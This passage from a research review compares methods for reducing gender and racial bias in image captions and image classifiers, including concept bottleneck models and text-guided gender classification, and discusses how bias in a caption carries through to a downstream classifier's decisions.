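| BioPro without the check | 20.3 | 61.9 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 |

An ideal method would reduce the middle column to zero and leave the last one at 80.3. BioPro's captions kept visible gender more often than those from either instruction, but still dropped it in about one clear photograph in nine. The stronger instruction removed the most guesses but also the most visible information. With LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model that already guessed less, BioPro lowered guesses only from 15.9 to 12.3 per cent, while gender words for clear photographs fell from 72.6 to 64.1 per cent.

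LIBRA made LLaVA-1.5 guess gender far more often, probably because every caption LIBRA was trained to restore contained a gender word. That training suited COCO captioners, which usually named a gender and sometimes named the wrong one. When a newer model writes "a person", LIBRA tends to replace the neutral word with a gendered one, which can add stereotypes to the newer model's captions.

These percentages count only gender words, whereas LIC measures clues to gender in the rest of the caption. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that gender and useful information may share directions inside a model, so removing gender can damage the useful information.

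### A classifier that uses only named concepts

Another approach is to leave the description alone and restrict what the classifier can do with it. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "kettle" or "soccer ball", and then classifies it from those scores alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions, one after the other:

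ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ),

where x is the image, ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the predicted label. This is the same arrangement as a text-only model that answers from a caption, except that the description consists of numbers. In principle, a classifier that receives only scores for stoves and kettles can't react to a face.

In practice, information about the face can still reach the classifier. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this information leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Captions leak gender similarly, but concept scores can leak much more because they are precise numbers.

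Concept scores can together reveal a person's gender even when each one differs only slightly between women and men. Suppose each score is, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher for women. The best guess about gender from one score is right 52 per cent of the time. If the scores vary independently, a guess based on the sum of 300 of them is right 81 per cent of the time.

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to reduce this bias, using about 20,800 photographs of men and women doing 200 activities. GPT-3 listed objects and features associated with each activity, and CLIP scored how well each photograph matched each item. A single layer then used weighted sums of these scores to choose an activity.

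One photograph of a person frying food shows why leakage is hard to remove. The concepts that contributed most were sensible, such as stove, kitchen and oven. But 332 concepts contributed in total, and the weakest 307 together had about as much influence as the strongest eight. When the researchers kept only the top 25, the model's answer changed from the correct "frying" to "cooking". The many small contributions can carry hidden information about a person, but they also help the model get the right answer.

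Deleting gendered concepts reduced bias only slightly or not at all. The concepts most useful for guessing gender included obvious clothing, such as a necktie and a blouse, but also clay, a mat and a mixer. When Tong and colleagues removed biased concepts and retrained the classifier, bias did not fall, probably because the new version learned to use the remaining scores differently. Setting the deleted scores to zero without retraining lowered bias by at most half a percentage point and accuracy by about 0.6 points. Deleting concepts can also remove visible evidence, since a nurse's uniform or a football may be the best clue to what someone is doing.

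Two other changes worked better. One keeps only an image's highest concept scores and sets the rest to zero, which removes many of the small leaks. The other, adversarial training, adds a second network that predicts gender from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to choose the right activity while making gender harder to predict.

To measure bias amplification, the researchers first check how well gender can be guessed from the predicted activities. They then subtract how well it can be guessed from the correct activities, with enough random errors added to match the model's performance.

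| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Bias amplification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses CLIP's image vectors directly | 44.10 | 8.68 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 42.83 | 7.21 |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51 | 8.19 |
| Concept bottleneck, highest scores only | 43.35 | 7.84 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 42.69 | 6.29 |

The best version had 28 per cent less bias amplification than the direct classifier, but was 1.4 points less accurate. Naming the concepts did little by itself to reduce the amplification. Most of the reduction came from adversarial training, which needs gender labels for the training photographs. Keeping only the highest scores doesn't require those labels, so a developer could use it for groups that nobody has annotated.

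Tong and colleagues measured only gender bias, and only in the final label. They didn't test whether the concept scores were stereotyped, although the scores came from CLIP, which associates some groups with crime. A security classifier with a concept such as "a weapon" could give an umbrella a higher score when a Black man is holding it than when someone else is. Keeping only the highest scores would then preserve the error, and the named concept would make the decision look well founded.

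### Captions that made a classifier more even

Text can also make a classifier fairer. In *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, Krishnan (2025) trained classifiers to tell men from women in celebrity photographs from CelebA. Gender classifiers often make more errors with some groups, especially Black women.

During training, Krishnan's most successful version combines the vector for each face with the vector for a caption. A small extra network learns to predict the caption's vector from the image. After training, the classifier receives only a photograph, and the extra network's predicted vector takes the place of the caption's.

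Krishnan compared two kinds of caption. One was an ordinary sentence that BLIP wrote from the photograph. The other was a text version of CelebA's labels, such as "Attractive", "Pointy Nose", "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male". The table shows accuracy on three other collections of faces, followed by the spread, which is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups defined by race and gender. A smaller spread means accuracy is more even across these groups.

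| Training | FairFace | UTKFace | DiveFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 84.3 (spread 7.8) | 87.9 (8.3) | 94.8 (4.1) |
| With BLIP captions | 87.7 (4.2) | 92.1 (4.3) | 97.2 (1.3) |
| With label captions | 84.5 (6.1) | 89.3 (6.8) | 96.6 (1.7) |

BLIP's captions made the classifier more accurate, and its accuracy more even across groups, on all three datasets. On FairFace, accuracy rose from 64 to 77 per cent for Black women. It fell for some groups, including Black men, from 89 to 85 per cent, but the gains were larger. On new photographs from CelebA, the captions made no real difference to the spread (1.29 without them, 1.30 with them). They seem to have helped mainly with faces unlike those in the training data.

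Label captions helped less. Krishnan suggests that BLIP's sentences contain richer context, while a list of labels is incomplete and includes irrelevant details. The labels may also tie gender to features such as lipstick, which could predict gender well among celebrities but poorly elsewhere. Using fewer labels didn't reliably solve the problem. One person chose three smaller sets, and on UTKFace a set of ten labels gave a spread of 9.0, worse than using no captions.

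The effect of captions also depends on how the classifier uses them. TandemNet, an older method for combining images with text, had a spread of 11.1 on FairFace with the same BLIP captions, so captions can make a classifier less even. Krishnan does not report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

The experiment also doesn't show that the captions were free of stereotypes. The label captions state the correct gender, and BLIP's probably often do too, since it tends to write "a man" or "a woman". Krishnan didn't test BLIP captions with the gender words removed. The classifier's task here is to recognise gender, so a caption that names it helps the classifier learn. In a hate or threat classifier, the same word could become a shortcut. The result is a good reason not to assume that adding descriptions always increases bias, but it concerns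 error rates in recognising gender, not beliefs about gender.

### From a fairer description to a fairer decision

No published study appears to have applied one of these methods to a model that describes people, passed the new descriptions to a separate classifier, and measured the classifier's errors by perceived group. Xiao and colleagues tested CED on descriptions and on multiple-choice answers, but the same model produced both. Two studies measured only captions (Hirota and colleagues; Lin and colleagues), and two measured only final labels (Tong and colleagues; Krishnan). Simpler measures, such as omitting identity terms or giving the classifier the image as well as the description, have not been tested this way either.

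A simple calculation shows why improvements in one link may not carry over to the other. Suppose a describer sometimes adds a loaded phrase such as "lurking near the door". It does so for a share q_A of harmless visitors from group A and a share q_B from group B. The classifier raises a false alarm for a share r₁ of descriptions with the phrase and a share r₀ of those without it. If the groups differ in nothing else, the gap in false alarms is

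(q_A − q_B) × (r₁ − r₀).

Suppose a phrase appears in descriptions of 10 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B, and the classifier's false alarm rate is 40 per cent with the phrase and 10 per cent without it. The gap between the groups' false alarm rates is then 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points. Halving the difference in how often the phrase appears for the two groups halves the gap, and so does halving the difference between the false alarm rates with and without the phrase. But if the phrase doesn't affect the classifier's output, correcting the describer's use of it leaves the false alarms unchanged.

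The formula also assumes that the person's group can affect the decision only through the phrase. Corrected descriptions may still mention different clothes or objects, and a classifier retrained on them could learn to rely on those details. When Tong and colleagues deleted gendered concepts, retraining brought the bias back through the remaining concepts. A test of the whole chain would therefore need to measure the classifier before and after retraining on the corrected descriptions. It would also need to count missed threats or hateful memes, because a description that omits a visible detail could lower false alarms simply by giving the classifier less information.
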